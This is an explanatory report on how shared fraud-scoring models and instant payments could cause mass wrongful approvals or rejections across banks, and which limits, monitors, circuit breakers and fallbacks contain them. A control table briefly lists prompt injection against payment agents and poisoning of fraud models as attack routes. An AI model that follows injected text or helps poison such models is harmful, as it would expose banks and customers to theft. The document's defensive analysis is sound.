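Banks largely treat fraud losses as a cost of doing business. Some people call mass approvals and mass rejections a structural risk because they come from how payment systems are arranged, with shared components, high speed and interdependent firms. A country could halve its number of frauds without changing this risk.

### Within one firm and across the financial system

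The word "structural" has two meanings here. Within a firm, it means that one component decides all the firm's payments. The mistyped threshold at the example bank, for instance, affects all 10 million of its daily payments but does not affect other banks.

Across the financial system, "structural" means that many firms share a weakness. If fifty banks buy the same fraud model and the supplier releases a version that doubles every fraud score, all fifty may start rejecting honest customers' payments in the same hour.

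A bank's own errors and faults at a shared supplier need different remedies. A bank can guard against its own typing errors, but it may not know which other banks use the same supplier. Only the supplier, or an authority with information from many firms, could tell how far a fault would spread.

The argument that the whole financial system is at risk has four premises:

1. Many payments depend on a few decision systems.
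2. The errors of those systems occur together.
3. Payments move faster than anyone can correct them.
4. The harm reaches people and firms other than the one that failed.

A single bank can suffer badly even if its errors are unrelated to those of other banks. The claim about the financial system is stronger and needs all four premises.

### Many payments depend on a few decision systems

Visa supplies card-issuing banks with fraud scores and processed 257.5 billion transactions in the year to September 2025, about 705 million a day. Mastercard said in 2024 that its Decision Intelligence service helped banks score 143 billion transactions a year. FICO, an American company whose Falcon software scores card payments for banks, says it protects four billion cards.

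If a fault in a fraud score covering as many payments as Visa's led banks to wrongly decline one extra payment in a hundred, about 7 million legitimate purchases would fail each day. That is more than three times as many as when the example bank declines a fifth of its legitimate payments.

All three figures come from companies with a commercial interest, and none measures market share. FICO counts cards, many of which people rarely use. The figures also overlap, since the card network, the bank's software supplier and the shop's payment processor may each score the same purchase.

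The British authorities' 2024 survey gives a more neutral measure, though it covers every use of AI in finance. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. For cloud computing, the top three made up 73%. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also lists heavy reliance on a few outside providers among the factors that amplify operational risk.

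The digital euro, an electronic form of cash that the European Central Bank plans to issue, would centralize part of fraud detection by design. In October 2025 the ECB chose Feedzai, a Portuguese fraud-detection company, to provide a central service that gives each payment a risk score. Banks and payment firms would receive the score and make their own decisions. A central service can detect patterns that no single bank can, such as one thief testing accounts at twenty banks, but an error in the service could also affect every bank that relied on it.

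The main objection to this premise is that a supplier's score rarely determines the whole decision. A bank can combine the score with its own rules and a model trained on its own customers. If the supplier's score suddenly doubled, a bank that declined payments only when its own model agreed would be affected much less than a bank that relied on the score alone.

Extra checks protect better against wrongful approvals than against wrongful rejections, however. Suppose three separate systems check a payment, and any one of them can stop it. Each has a 1% chance a year of a fault that makes it approve everything, and another 1% chance of a fault that makes it reject everything. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one system starts rejecting everything during the year is

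1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%.

All three checks would have to fail at the same time to let all fraud through, and the chance that they even fail in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million. A bank that adds a second and third check therefore becomes much safer from thieves but about three times as likely to reject its customers' payments because of a fault.

Smaller banks probably add less of their own. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium is a group of experts from banks, technology companies and universities that advises the British authorities. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members thought in February 2026 that smaller firms were less willing to build their own models and more comfortable relying on outside products. A small bank that installs a supplier's model with the supplier's recommended threshold has little other protection if the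 model fails.

If a bank's own systems are down, the card networks Visa and Mastercard can approve or decline payments on its behalf, which the industry calls stand-in processing. This keeps customers' cards working, but it also means that a bank depends most on the network when its own systems are unavailable.

So the premise is largely true of the scores but only partly true of the decisions. The share of payments whose outcome would change if a supplier's score were wrong would be a better measure than the number of cards the supplier covers, but no public figure for that share exists.

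### Errors that occur together

Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance a year of a serious failure in their fraud-detection systems. If the failures are independent, the probability that exactly k banks fail in a given year is

C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of ten. Adding this up for k from 5 to 10 gives about 0.000000024. In other words, half the banks or more would fail in the same year with a probability of about 2 in 100 million.

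Now suppose all ten use the same model, which has a 1% chance a year of a fault that affects all of them. The probability that five or more fail is then 1 in 100, about 400,000 times as high.

The table adds a third case, in which a tenth of each bank's risk comes from a shared component and the rest from its own systems.

| | Independent | One-tenth shared | One shared model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
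| Average number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank fails | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.0000024% | 0.1% | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in every case, so nobody could detect the difference by counting failures over a few years. The banks with one shared model would even look safer, because most years would pass without a failure. Even when only a tenth of the risk is shared, five or more banks fail together about 40,000 times as often as when the risks are independent.

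Banks have good reason to share a model anyway, because a supplier that sees payments from thousands of banks can learn about a new fraud sooner than any one of them. The computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed this kind of choice in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two companies hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluator, and the algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator alone.

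"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that two companies can each have a reason to use the same hiring algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if neither did. When both use it, they make the same mistakes, so a good candidate the algorithm underrates gets no second opinion. Each company considers only its own accuracy, so neither takes that loss into account. Ordinary errors are enough to produce this result, without a breakdown or an attack.

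Banks don't compete for payments the way those companies compete for candidates, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But when one card fails and a customer tries another, the customer does depend on a second bank's decision. At the example bank's rate of 0.2% false declines, the chance that two unrelated banks both wrongly decline the same honest purchase is 0.002 × 0.002, or one in 250,000. If both banks use the same model and it makes the same error for both, the chance is one in 500. The customer may then be unable to pay with any card, even though each bank's overall rate of false declines looks normal.

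Different models can also make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This matters most for the agents that banks might use to review alerts, since two banks with agents from rival suppliers may still release the same fraudulent payment.

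The evidence for fraud scores is less direct. It comes from attacks that researchers designed against one model and then used on another, as Carminati and colleagues did with bank transfers. The attacker's detector and the bank's were trained on similar payments and missed similar kinds of fraud.

However, banks differ in their customers, data and thresholds, which might keep an error at one bank from spreading to another. If a new version doubles every score, a bank that declines only payments scored above 40% will see little change, but one with a 2% threshold will decline many more legitimate payments. These differences protect the banks as a group much better when they are large. Suppose a shared fault strikes, and each of the ten banks has a 50% chance of escaping it, independently of the others. Five or more would still fail 62% of the time. If each bank's chance of escaping were 80%,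 that figure would fall to about 3%.

Members of the AI Consortium answered this objection by noting that speed, autonomy and common dependencies can cause failures to coincide within and between firms, even if the AI models differ. Two banks with unrelated models may buy the same data about customers' devices. If that feed starts labelling every phone as new, both models will flag many more payments as suspicious. In the PayPal incident, several banks' separate security systems reacted to the same faulty debits within days.

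The consortium's members spoke for themselves, not for their employers or the Bank of England, and the Bank's minutes contain no example of such a failure. But similar failures have happened in other software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks and airlines that had little else in common. The consortium's members also worried about suppliers changing their products at short notice, which leaves firms little time to test the changes.

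Such updates may become more frequent. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) considers three scenarios for how AI that finds software flaws could affect the financial system. In all three, firms have to repair their software much faster and more often, and the haste leads to more mistakes and outages. In the middle scenario, large firms protect their own systems reasonably well, and the main danger is disruption to suppliers, software components and services that many firms share. A supplier that shuts down a service as a precaution could cause the same disruption as an attacker.

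A shared supplier also makes repair more uncertain. One correction fixes every bank if the supplier finds the fault quickly, but if each bank needs individual help, the supplier may be unable to support them all at once. The Bank of England includes this problem in its worst-case scenario. Its scenarios are about cyberattacks, and it doesn't estimate how likely each one is. They support the idea that shared components can disrupt many firms at once, but they don't show that fraud models have done so.

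### Payments that move faster than corrections

A bank that wrongly approves a payment has to notice the mistake, decide what to do and get the money back. If each euro instant payment takes ten seconds, the same money could in theory pass through 180 accounts during the half-hour attack in the earlier example. Each transfer may involve another bank that has to act before anyone can freeze the money.

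The amounts at stake have grown too. The euro scheme removed its general limit of €100,000 per instant payment in October 2025, although customers can set their own limits. In the same month, banks in the euro area had to start offering instant transfers to all customers who can make ordinary ones. Britain's Faster Payments system allows up to £1 million per transfer. The US Federal Reserve raised the limit on FedNow, its instant payment system, to $10 million in November 2025.

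Higher limits let criminals steal the same amount with fewer payments. In the earlier example, they took €15 million before recoveries by sending 30,000 payments of €500. With payments of €1 million, they would need only fifteen. A sudden rise in the number of payments is a good warning sign of the first theft, but fifteen payments are too few to cause a noticeable rise.

These are the highest amounts the systems will carry. Banks usually set much lower limits for ordinary customers, so a thief who takes over a personal account can't normally send £1 million from it. The system limits matter most for business accounts and for thieves who can change the bank's settings, as some of the criminals Visa described could.

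One objection is that payments aren't as irreversible as this suggests. British banks can hold suspicious transfers, Brazil's central bank blocked most of the money that thieves had tried to take from HSBC, and banks can reverse card payments and direct debits long after the purchase.

Holds are especially weak against a mass approval, because a bank can hold a transfer only if something makes it suspicious. If the fraud score is what normally raises suspicion, a fault that lowers every score also removes the reason to hold any payment. A hold gives independent protection only if it rests on separate evidence, such as a simple limit on first payments to a new payee or an alert from the receiving bank. Staff could order a general hold once they know about the failure, but the first payments would already have gone through.

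The success of a recall depends on how soon someone notices the fraud. The HSBC case went far better than most disputes over Pix transfers, probably because the authorities noticed the theft itself and didn't have to wait for thousands of customers to complain.

Speed matters in a different way when a system wrongly rejects payments. The money stays where it was, so nobody has to recover it, and the customer can try again after the repair. But the delay can cause harm that the repair doesn't undo if the payment was for wages, a house purchase or a train that has since left.

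The premise therefore holds for instant transfers and cash withdrawals, but is weak for cards and direct debits. It will apply to more payments as more of them become instant. AI agents could have a similar effect by shortening the time between an instruction and a payment. Members of the AI Consortium thought these agents might act too quickly for current procedures, in which staff refer problems to someone senior enough to stop them.

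### Harm that reaches other people and firms

Customers, shops and other banks bear much of the cost of a bank's mistakes, and how much depends on the reimbursement rules. If the bank's shareholders bore the whole cost, the bank would have a strong reason to prevent mistakes, and the authorities could leave the matter to its managers.

When a thief makes a payment without the customer's permission, the customer's bank in Britain or the European Union must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. Customers may have to pay up to £35 of the loss in Britain or €50 in the EU, and more if they were grossly negligent.

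If a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money, the rules differ much more. In Britain, the sending bank must reimburse most victims and can claim half of that from the firm that received the money. Suppose a fault at a large British bank lets through 1,000 such frauds of £10,000 each. The bank pays out £10 million and claims back £5 million from the receiving firms. A small payment firm that held the accounts for a fifth of the stolen money would owe £1 million, even though the fault was in the sending bank's system. The bank need not refund more than £85,000 per victim, so someone who lost a house deposit of £200,000 could be left £115,000 short.

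The EU gives scam victims no general right to a refund. In November 2025, negotiators for its governments and parliament agreed on new rules that would make banks refund customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank. Victims of similar tricks would have weaker protection. If scam payments were approved en masse, banks would therefore bear more of the losses in Britain than in the EU, where more would fall on customers.

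The British split also affects where a bank sets its threshold. If the example bank can recover half of a €100 fraud from the receiving firm, its own loss falls to €50 and the threshold rises from 4.8% to

5 / (5 + 50) ≈ 9.1%.

The bank would then approve some payments that it would decline if it counted everyone's losses. The split gives receiving banks a reason to find and close criminals' accounts, but it also leaves each bank with only part of the cost of its own errors.

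Neither set of rules entitles a shop to a similar refund for a sale lost when a bank wrongly declines a customer. The example bank loses €5 on a false decline, while the shop may lose a much larger profit and the customer may miss something very important to them. Banks therefore have more reason to avoid mass approvals than mass rejections.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the British financial system as a whole, has made the same general point about AI agents. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says that firms deciding whether to use such agents may not take full account of the harm to others, and gives an increase in payments fraud as one of two examples.

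Blocked payments can also leave other banks short of cash. Banks pay each other from accounts at the central bank, and they rely on money received during the day to fund the payments they send. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used records of large payments between American banks to simulate a day on which a cyberattack left one bank able to receive money but not send any.

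The attacked bank accumulates cash that other banks expected to receive. An attack on any one of the five most active banks left an average of 38% of the rest of the network with unusually low reserves. If other banks responded by holding back their own payments, the missed payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily economic output. The researchers also warned that an outside supplier could connect banks that otherwise have little to do with each other.

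These striking results concern wholesale payments, the very large transfers that banks make to each other for themselves and their biggest clients. Those transfers don't normally go through a consumer fraud filter. The simulated bank also stops sending money altogether, whereas a faulty filter would probably block only some payments. And if a bank declines a card purchase, the customer may pay with another bank's card, so some of the money still reaches the shop.

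A rough calculation shows how much smaller the effect could be. Suppose there are 21 banks like the example bank, and each sends and receives €1 billion a day, spread evenly among the others. If one bank's filter blocks 20% of its outgoing payments, that bank keeps €200 million it would have sent, and each of the other 20 receives €10 million less than usual. That is 1% of a normal day's receipts, which a well-run bank should be able to cover easily.

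Suppose ten of the 21 banks share the faulty filter. Each of the 11 healthy banks gets half of its money from those ten, so its receipts fall by 10%, or €100 million, while it still has to make all its own payments. This shortfall is ten times as large as when only one bank has the faulty filter. It is still far smaller than the collapse in the New York simulation, and a central bank could lend the missing cash. Cash shortages from a consumer fraud filter would become dangerous only if many large banks failed together, if the same filter also blocked large business payments, or if banks began to hoard cash because they didn't know what was wrong.

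That last reaction is the hardest to predict. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, warned finance ministers about it in 2026. He wrote that an attack on or outage at a major technology provider could undermine confidence across financial markets, according to Mint's *AI cyber risk is biggest immediate threat to global financial system*. Thailand's account freezes caused a similar loss of confidence on a smaller scale.

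The fourth premise is clearly true of customers, shops and receiving banks. It is much less certain that the harm would spread from bank to bank through a shortage of cash, and the New York study is weak evidence that it would.

### What the authorities have concluded

No official body has published an assessment of the risk that fraud models could approve or reject payments in large numbers across many banks. The closest is the Financial Policy Committee's work on AI.

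In March 2026, the committee found little evidence that financial firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. Firms had mostly kept it out of core decisions because it was hard to interpret and predict, and they thought the possible harm outweighed the gains. But the committee judged that the risks were likely to increase, possibly quickly, as the technology improved and firms changed their minds.

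The committee's finding gives little evidence either way about whether the fraud filters already in use are a structural risk. The committee used "advanced AI" to mean complex deep learning, generative AI and agents, and its examples of core decisions were lending, insurance and trading. Most of the gradient-boosted models that score payments don't fit that description.

The committee asked the Bank of England and the FCA to examine agents in payments and financial markets more closely. Parliament's Treasury Committee had already accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank rejected in April. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations.

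By July, Bank of England staff were studying agents in payments in detail. The Bank said that agents could make payments faster and more numerous, with large economic benefits, but that they raised questions about fraud detection, liability and the cash needed to deal with failed or reversed payments. It also cited an International Monetary Fund concern that AI systems give probabilistic answers, while payment systems need predictable and legally certain outcomes. A fraud score is also a probability, but a fixed model and threshold will treat two identical payments the same way, whereas an agent might approve one and query the other.

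The committee returned to the subject in its November assessment. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it considered agents to be still in limited use in systemically important functions, and it called for stronger safeguards as firms give agents more authority. It found that the rules on accountability, liability and compensation were still unsettled when an automated transaction goes wrong. Firms would also need to establish which system had started a payment, for whom, and with what authority. The article mentions no new rule for payments.

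The committee also warned that many agents reacting to the same information could make deposits move faster and leave banks and regulators less time to respond. This resembles the argument about shared fraud models, except that a bank can end that failure by repairing the faulty model. Agents could cause a rapid movement of deposits even if they all did what their owners asked, so there may be nothing to repair.

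The 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA helps explain why the committee is more worried about the future than the present. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, according to Legal 500. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could take actions within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of work, so an agent that sorts documents counts as much as one that releases payments.

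The authorities have been firmer about shared suppliers. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat than before and says common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between firms. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, Reuters) reports that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to depend on a single provider of critical software.

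Britain has created a regime that lets the authorities oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. In July, the Financial Policy Committee stressed the importance of putting it into operation. In October, the finance minister asked the committee to monitor the regime, including the risks from many firms relying on the same suppliers, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026). It is unclear whether the regime would cover a company that sells fraud scores. Such a company is small compared with a cloud provider, but an error in its scores could stop more payments than many cloud outages do. The Bank of England has acknowledged that some important suppliers may fall below the threshold for direct oversight and is considering how resilient they should be.

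The FCA's guidance, as described in The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments started by AI agents at all and what liabilities they would take on. Senior managers remain responsible for a firm's compliance even when another company supplied the AI. A bank that buys its fraud model may therefore have to answer for an error it shares with every other customer of the same supplier.

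## Controls outside the model: limits, circuit breakers and fallback

Banks protect fraud-detection systems much as they protect other important software. Access control restricts who can change the system, so a thief who can't get an administrator's password can't easily raise the threshold. A good log of who changed what lets the bank find an altered setting and restore the old one.

### What access control and logging miss

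Neither measure does much against evasion or poisoning, because the attacker doesn't need a staff login. He makes payments as any other payer would, but with a stolen card or a customer's account. Access control is also weak against criminals with valid credentials, which the Pix thieves used to get into C&M Software.

Logging alone doesn't stop losses. If the earlier attack, which cost the example bank €400,000 a minute after recoveries, began at 2 a.m. and nobody read the logs until 8 a.m., the bank could in theory lose €144 million. The criminals would probably run out of accounts before the loss reached that amount.

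| Route | Access control | Logging | Cap on money leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Little effect | Helps find the pattern later | Limits the loss |
| Poisoning through payments | Little effect | Helps find the false labels | Limits the loss |
| Altered settings or data feeds | Makes the attack harder | Shows which login made the change | Limits the loss if the attacker can't alter the cap |
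| Forged approvals at the switch | Makes the attack harder | Helps expose the mismatch | Works only if enforced beyond the switch |
| Prompt injection | Restricts what the agent can do | Helps find the hidden text | Limits the loss |

A cap works against many kinds of manipulation because it doesn't depend on recognising fraud. It doesn't stop an attacker who wants legitimate payments rejected, and can even help them.

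### Limits that hold whatever the score says

In the earlier attack, criminals sent 1,000 payments of €500 a minute for half an hour, and the bank lost €12 million after recovering a fifth of the money. Suppose the bank lets no more than €2 million leave in any 60 minutes for new payees, meaning accounts that the customer has never paid before. If all the stolen money goes to new payees, the most the bank can lose in that hour is

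€2 million × 0.8 = €1.6 million.

The bank can enforce an hourly limit on the total value of payments without knowing how criminals fooled the model, or even that they did. The limit should apply to any 60-minute period. If a €2 million limit reset on the hour, criminals could send €2 million at 2:59 and another €2 million at 3:01.

Legitimate payments count toward the same cap. Suppose 2% of the example bank's payments, worth €20 million a day, go to new payees. They use about €830,000 of the cap in an average hour, and the attackers can use the remaining €1.17 million in a little over two minutes. After that, the bank starts rejecting transfers to new payees, including about 140 legitimate ones a minute. Some room opens up as older payments drop out of the 60-minute window, but the attackers will take most of it because their attempts outnumber legitimate ones by seven to one. The cap therefore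 limits the mass approval but causes a mass rejection of payments to new payees, although the other 98% of payments still go through.

Someone who only wants to cause disruption could use up the cap by moving his own money between accounts he controls. The bank can make this harder by also setting smaller limits for each customer and device. If each customer can send at most €1,000 an hour to new payees, an attacker needs almost 1,200 accounts to use up the €1.17 million. Since November 2024, for example, Pix users in Brazil can send only R$200 per payment and R$1,000 per day from a device they haven't registered, according to Banco Central do Brasil.

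An hourly cap also doesn't stop a thief who spreads out the theft. If he takes just under €1.17 million every hour, he never reaches the limit and collects about €28 million a day. A daily cap of €24 million would cut his take to €4 million, since honest customers use the other €20 million. But a daily cap can also block honest customers on busy days. Pix handled 313 million payments on its busiest day in December 2025, about 25% more than the average day that month. On a similar day at the example bank, honest customers would reach the daily cap without any attack.

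The bank also has to store the cap where the attacker can't change it. If the cap is stored beside the fraud threshold, a thief with an administrator's login can raise both.

### Brazil's transfer limits

In September 2025, after the C&M and Sinqia thefts, Brazil's central bank capped Pix transfers at R$15,000 for institutions that it had not licensed or that connected to the financial network through a technology provider. The central bank's settlement system automatically rejects larger transfers, so a thief inside the provider's systems can't turn off the limit. A similar rule covers TED, an older type of bank transfer, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Informe STR 020/2025* (2025).

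Gabriel Galípolo, the central bank's governor, said that 99% of corporate transfers were below the limit. He also said that a limit forces attackers "to carry out a larger number of operations", according to Malaya's *Brazil’s central bank enhances security of the financial system* (2025). The C&M thieves took R$813 million with a few hundred transfers. Under the limit, they would have needed at least 54,200, which a small payment firm should notice in the early hours of the morning. But the rule limits the size of each transfer and not the total, so it works only if someone monitors the number of transfers.

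The cap also burdens honest firms. A company paying a supplier R$200,000 needs fourteen transfers or an account at another bank. Bloomberg's *Fintechs Face New Rules in Brazil as Cyberattacks Show Gaps* (2025) reports that the largest fintechs, such as Nubank's parent company, were unaffected because they already had licensed subsidiaries. The burden therefore fell mostly on smaller firms.

The central bank designed the cap on provider connections to be temporary. According to the law firm Demarest, an institution can have it lifted if its provider completes a new accreditation process and the institution supplies an assurance report. Clic Portela's *BC aperta regras de provedores de TI para instituições financeiras* reports that in January 2026 the central bank extended the transition from four months to eight and kept the cap in place during that period.

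Some evidence suggests that the cap helped. Attackers diverted about R$1.5 billion in 2025, according to Estado de Minas' *BC estuda limitar acesso ao Pix a instituições mais vulneráveis* (2026). The C&M and Sinqia thefts, both of which came before the cap, total R$1.52 billion. Even allowing for rounding, other large thefts in the last four months of the year are unlikely. But four months is a short time, and the central bank tightened several other rules in the same month as the cap.

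The attacks also resumed. In January 2026, thieves diverted money from a pooled account at Banco do Nordeste, and in March thieves took about R$100 million from BTG Pactual's reserves at the central bank. BTG is a large licensed bank, so the cap would have applied only if the bank connected through a provider, and the reports contain no mention of one.

By July 2026, Brazil's central bank was considering limits on the hours, days or amounts of Pix transfers at institutions with weak security, Estado de Minas reports. Existing rules required it to start penalty proceedings first, which an official described as slow and likely to end up in court. The bank had also sent every institution it regulates a questionnaire with more than 400 questions. Limits based on the answers would spare well-protected firms but depend on honest and accurate self-assessment.

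### Monitoring approvals, outflows and test payments

If a fault makes the example bank approve everything, declines fall from about 19 a minute to zero. Assuming that declines occur independently at a steady average of 19.4 a minute, the probability of a minute without any is

e^(−19.4) ≈ 1 in 270 million.

That would happen by chance about once in 500 years, so the bank can raise the alarm within a minute.

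Real traffic varies more than this. If the bank has only a tenth as many payments at four in the morning, it expects about two declines a minute, and one minute in seven will have none. It then has to wait about ten minutes to be equally sure. Declines also come in bursts, for example when a thief tests a batch of stolen cards. The bank should therefore compare each minute with the same hour on similar days, and check both the number of declines and their share of payments.

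A targeted attack may leave the number of declines unchanged. If criminals send 1,000 frauds a minute and the system approves them all, the bank still declines about 19 other payments a minute, and the share it declines falls only from 0.28% to 0.24%. The bank needs to watch the kind of payment that the criminals use. Here, transfers to new payees rise from about 140 a minute to 1,140, and their value rises 37-fold, from €14,000 to €514,000.

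Monitoring the total value of payments can reveal an attack that monitoring their number would miss. If the thief sent only 28 payments a minute at €500 each, he would raise the number of transfers to new payees by a fifth, which might look like a busy morning, but he would double their total value.

Watching more measures increases the number of false alarms. If a bank checks 200 measures every minute and each gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, staff get about 29 false alarms a day and will soon learn to ignore them. If the false alarm rate is one in a million, they get about two a week, but some real attacks take longer to notice.

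Test payments can reveal a fault before criminals exploit it. The bank regularly sends its own payments through the live system, including some that should always be declined and ordinary purchases that should always be approved. A wrong approval is a warning of mass approval, and a wrong decline is a warning of mass rejection. Because the bank already knows the right answer, it gets these results within seconds, while fraud labels can take months.

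The test payments have to cover the parts of the system that an attacker might change. If someone switches off the threshold only for transfers to one country, a test payment to another country won't reveal it. Testing 200 combinations of country and payment type every ten minutes takes only 20 payments a minute. Those tests would still have missed FASTCash, because the hackers' software forged approvals only for particular card numbers. The tests also wouldn't reveal a single criminal account on an allowlist.

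Test payments can also cause harm if the bank handles them carelessly. They should move money only between accounts the bank owns, and the bank has to remove them from the training data so they don't poison the model. It should also keep their details secret, because an insider who knows which accounts are tests could disable the checks on every account except those.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

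Alarms still need someone to respond, and attackers often choose times when few staff are working. The C&M theft took place in the early hours and BTG Pactual's on a Sunday. A circuit breaker automatically slows or stops payments when a measured value crosses a limit, without waiting for staff. A kill switch lets a person or program take a whole system out of service.

Brazil's central bank introduced a circuit breaker in March 2026 for the accounts from which institutions settle their Pix payments. According to Agência Brasil's *BC reforça segurança em contas de instituições no sistema de pagamento* (2026), an institution can set a minimum balance. If the account falls to that level, the central bank's system blocks all new payments until the institution unblocks the account by hand. The central bank announced the measure two days after the BTG theft but denied that the theft had prompted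 it.

Suppose a payment firm has R$500 million in this account and sets the minimum at R$400 million. Thieves can then take at most R$100 million if no other money moves. Incoming payments would let them take more, while ordinary outgoing payments would trigger the block sooner. A firm that sets the minimum too high risks blocking its own customers' payments on a busy day. The function is optional, so it protects only firms that turn it on and choose a sensible minimum.

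BTG Pactual took a more drastic step and suspended Pix altogether after noticing unusual activity on the morning of Sunday 22 March. *BTG inicia restabelecimento do serviço de Pix após suspensão* (2026) reports that it began restoring the service the next morning. An unnamed source close to the bank said the bank had recovered about 70% of the stolen R$100 million by Sunday night. This is consistent with The Paypers' *BTG Pactual suspends Pix after USD 18 million attack* (2026), which reports that R$20–40 million was still under investigation. The bank said nobody had accessed customers' accounts, but its customers lost Pix for most of a day. Nobody outside the bank knows how much more the thieves would have taken if it had not suspended Pix.

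For a larger institution or a shared supplier, stopping everything could be worse than the attack. Some members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium questioned whether kill switches could unintentionally disrupt critical functions, for example if shutting off one system also impeded payments across the financial system. Other members thought preset circuit breakers might be appropriate for some high-risk uses of AI.

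Simple arithmetic supports both views. Stopping all payments at the example bank blocks about 6,900 honest payments a minute. At €5 each, this costs about €35,000, while the attack costs €400,000 a minute. If p is the probability that an alarm is genuine, a complete stop is worthwhile when

p > €35,000 / €400,000 ≈ 9%.

But €5 is probably too low when nobody can pay. At €50 per blocked payment, the bank needs to be about 86% sure. If it stops only transfers to new payees, it blocks about 140 honest payments a minute, which cost €700 at €5 each, and p needs to be only about 0.2%. A bank can therefore make a partial stop on much weaker evidence, even automatically, and keep the complete stop for when staff are nearly certain. A partial stop works only if the bank can tell which payments are affected, as the German banks could when they blocked only PayPal's.

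The bank can also tighten its limits in stages. When transfers to new payees reach €1.2 million in an hour, it might ask customers for another identity check. At €1.6 million, it might hold the larger transfers, and at €2 million it might stop all transfers to new payees. Most honest customers could still pay during the first stage, and staff would have time to investigate before the last. An attack moving €500,000 a minute, though, would get from the first stage to the last in under two minutes.

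Restarting can cause a second failure. After a half-hour stop, the example bank has about 208,000 payments waiting. If customers all try again at once, the bank gets 30 times its usual traffic for a minute. Some customers will have tried several times, and a model that counts recent payments may flag these attempts as fraud. The bank could instead process payments at twice the normal rate, which would clear the backlog in another half hour. It also needs to check for duplicates, as Hessische Landesbank did after the PayPal failure.

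Staff should rehearse using these controls before an emergency. They need to know who can order a stop, how to confirm that an attacker has gone, and which payments to release first. The Bank of England's consortium discussed wargaming as a way to explore how AI systems might behave under stress. Rehearsals on a copy of the system may miss problems that arise with live traffic, so a bank might also practise a partial stop on a small group of real payments at a quiet time.

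### What to do without the fraud model

A bank that stops using its fraud model needs another way to decide which payments to approve. The simplest fallbacks are to approve every payment that passes basic checks, such as whether the account has enough money, or to decline every payment. A third option is to use a few rules with low limits, for example accepting small purchases at shops the customer has used before.

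The table compares the three for one hour at the example bank. It assumes the simple rules decline 10% of legitimate payments, stop half of all frauds, and limit the rest to an average of €50 each. The attack is again 1,000 frauds a minute, each worth €500 unless limited, and the bank recovers a fifth of the stolen money.

| Fallback mode | Cost without an attack | Cost during an attack |
|---|---:|---:|
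| Approve everything | €42,000 | €24.0 million |
| Simple rules with low limits | €219,000 | €1.4 million |
| Decline everything | €2.1 million | €2.1 million |

Approving everything is cheapest if no criminals are ready to take advantage. If q is the probability of an attack during that hour, the simple rules become the better choice when

q > (€219,000 − €42,000) / (€24.0 million − €1.2 million) ≈ 0.8%.

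The attack accounts for €1.2 million of the rules' cost. A bank that takes its model down for ten minutes of unannounced maintenance might reasonably approve every payment during that time. If the model has failed for unknown reasons, or criminals may have caused the failure, the bank should assume the probability is above 0.8%. Criminals who learn that a bank approves everything when its model is down also have a reason to crash the model.

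Declining everything is never the best option in this example, but it might be if the bank had lost control of its payment switch or couldn't trust its customer data. If the simple rules use the same broken data feed as the model, the fallback will fail too. The bank should therefore store the data the rules need, such as each customer's usual shops, in a separate place.

### Stand-in processing by card networks

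When a bank's systems are down, stand-in processing lets the card network approve or decline payments using limits the bank set in advance. Every card issuer on Visa's network has this service, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*.

Traditional stand-in rules are crude. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, an undated account of a service launched in 2020, explains that they treated all of an issuer's cards with the same opening digits alike, whatever each customer's history. Visa found that banks set the rules too cautiously. Stand-in processing approved 67% of payments, compared with 93% when the banks decided for themselves. During an eight-hour outage at a Canadian processor in February 2019, stand-in processing, which is meant to keep cards working, declined all 600,000 payments.

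Visa's AI version learns from past payments to predict what each bank would have decided. It predicts declines in general rather than fraud specifically, and most declines have other causes, such as an insufficient balance. Visa reports that its own model matched the banks' decisions more than 95% of the time, and that during an outage at one European bank it raised approvals of online and other remote purchases by more than 30%. The higher approval rate doesn't show how many of the extra payments were fraudulent.

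Mastercard advertises a similar service that uses more than 200 variables. Banks can add a spending limit for each card and prepare separate settings for planned maintenance and for cyberattacks. Separate settings make sense because criminals are much more likely to be waiting to exploit an outage during a cyberattack than during planned maintenance.

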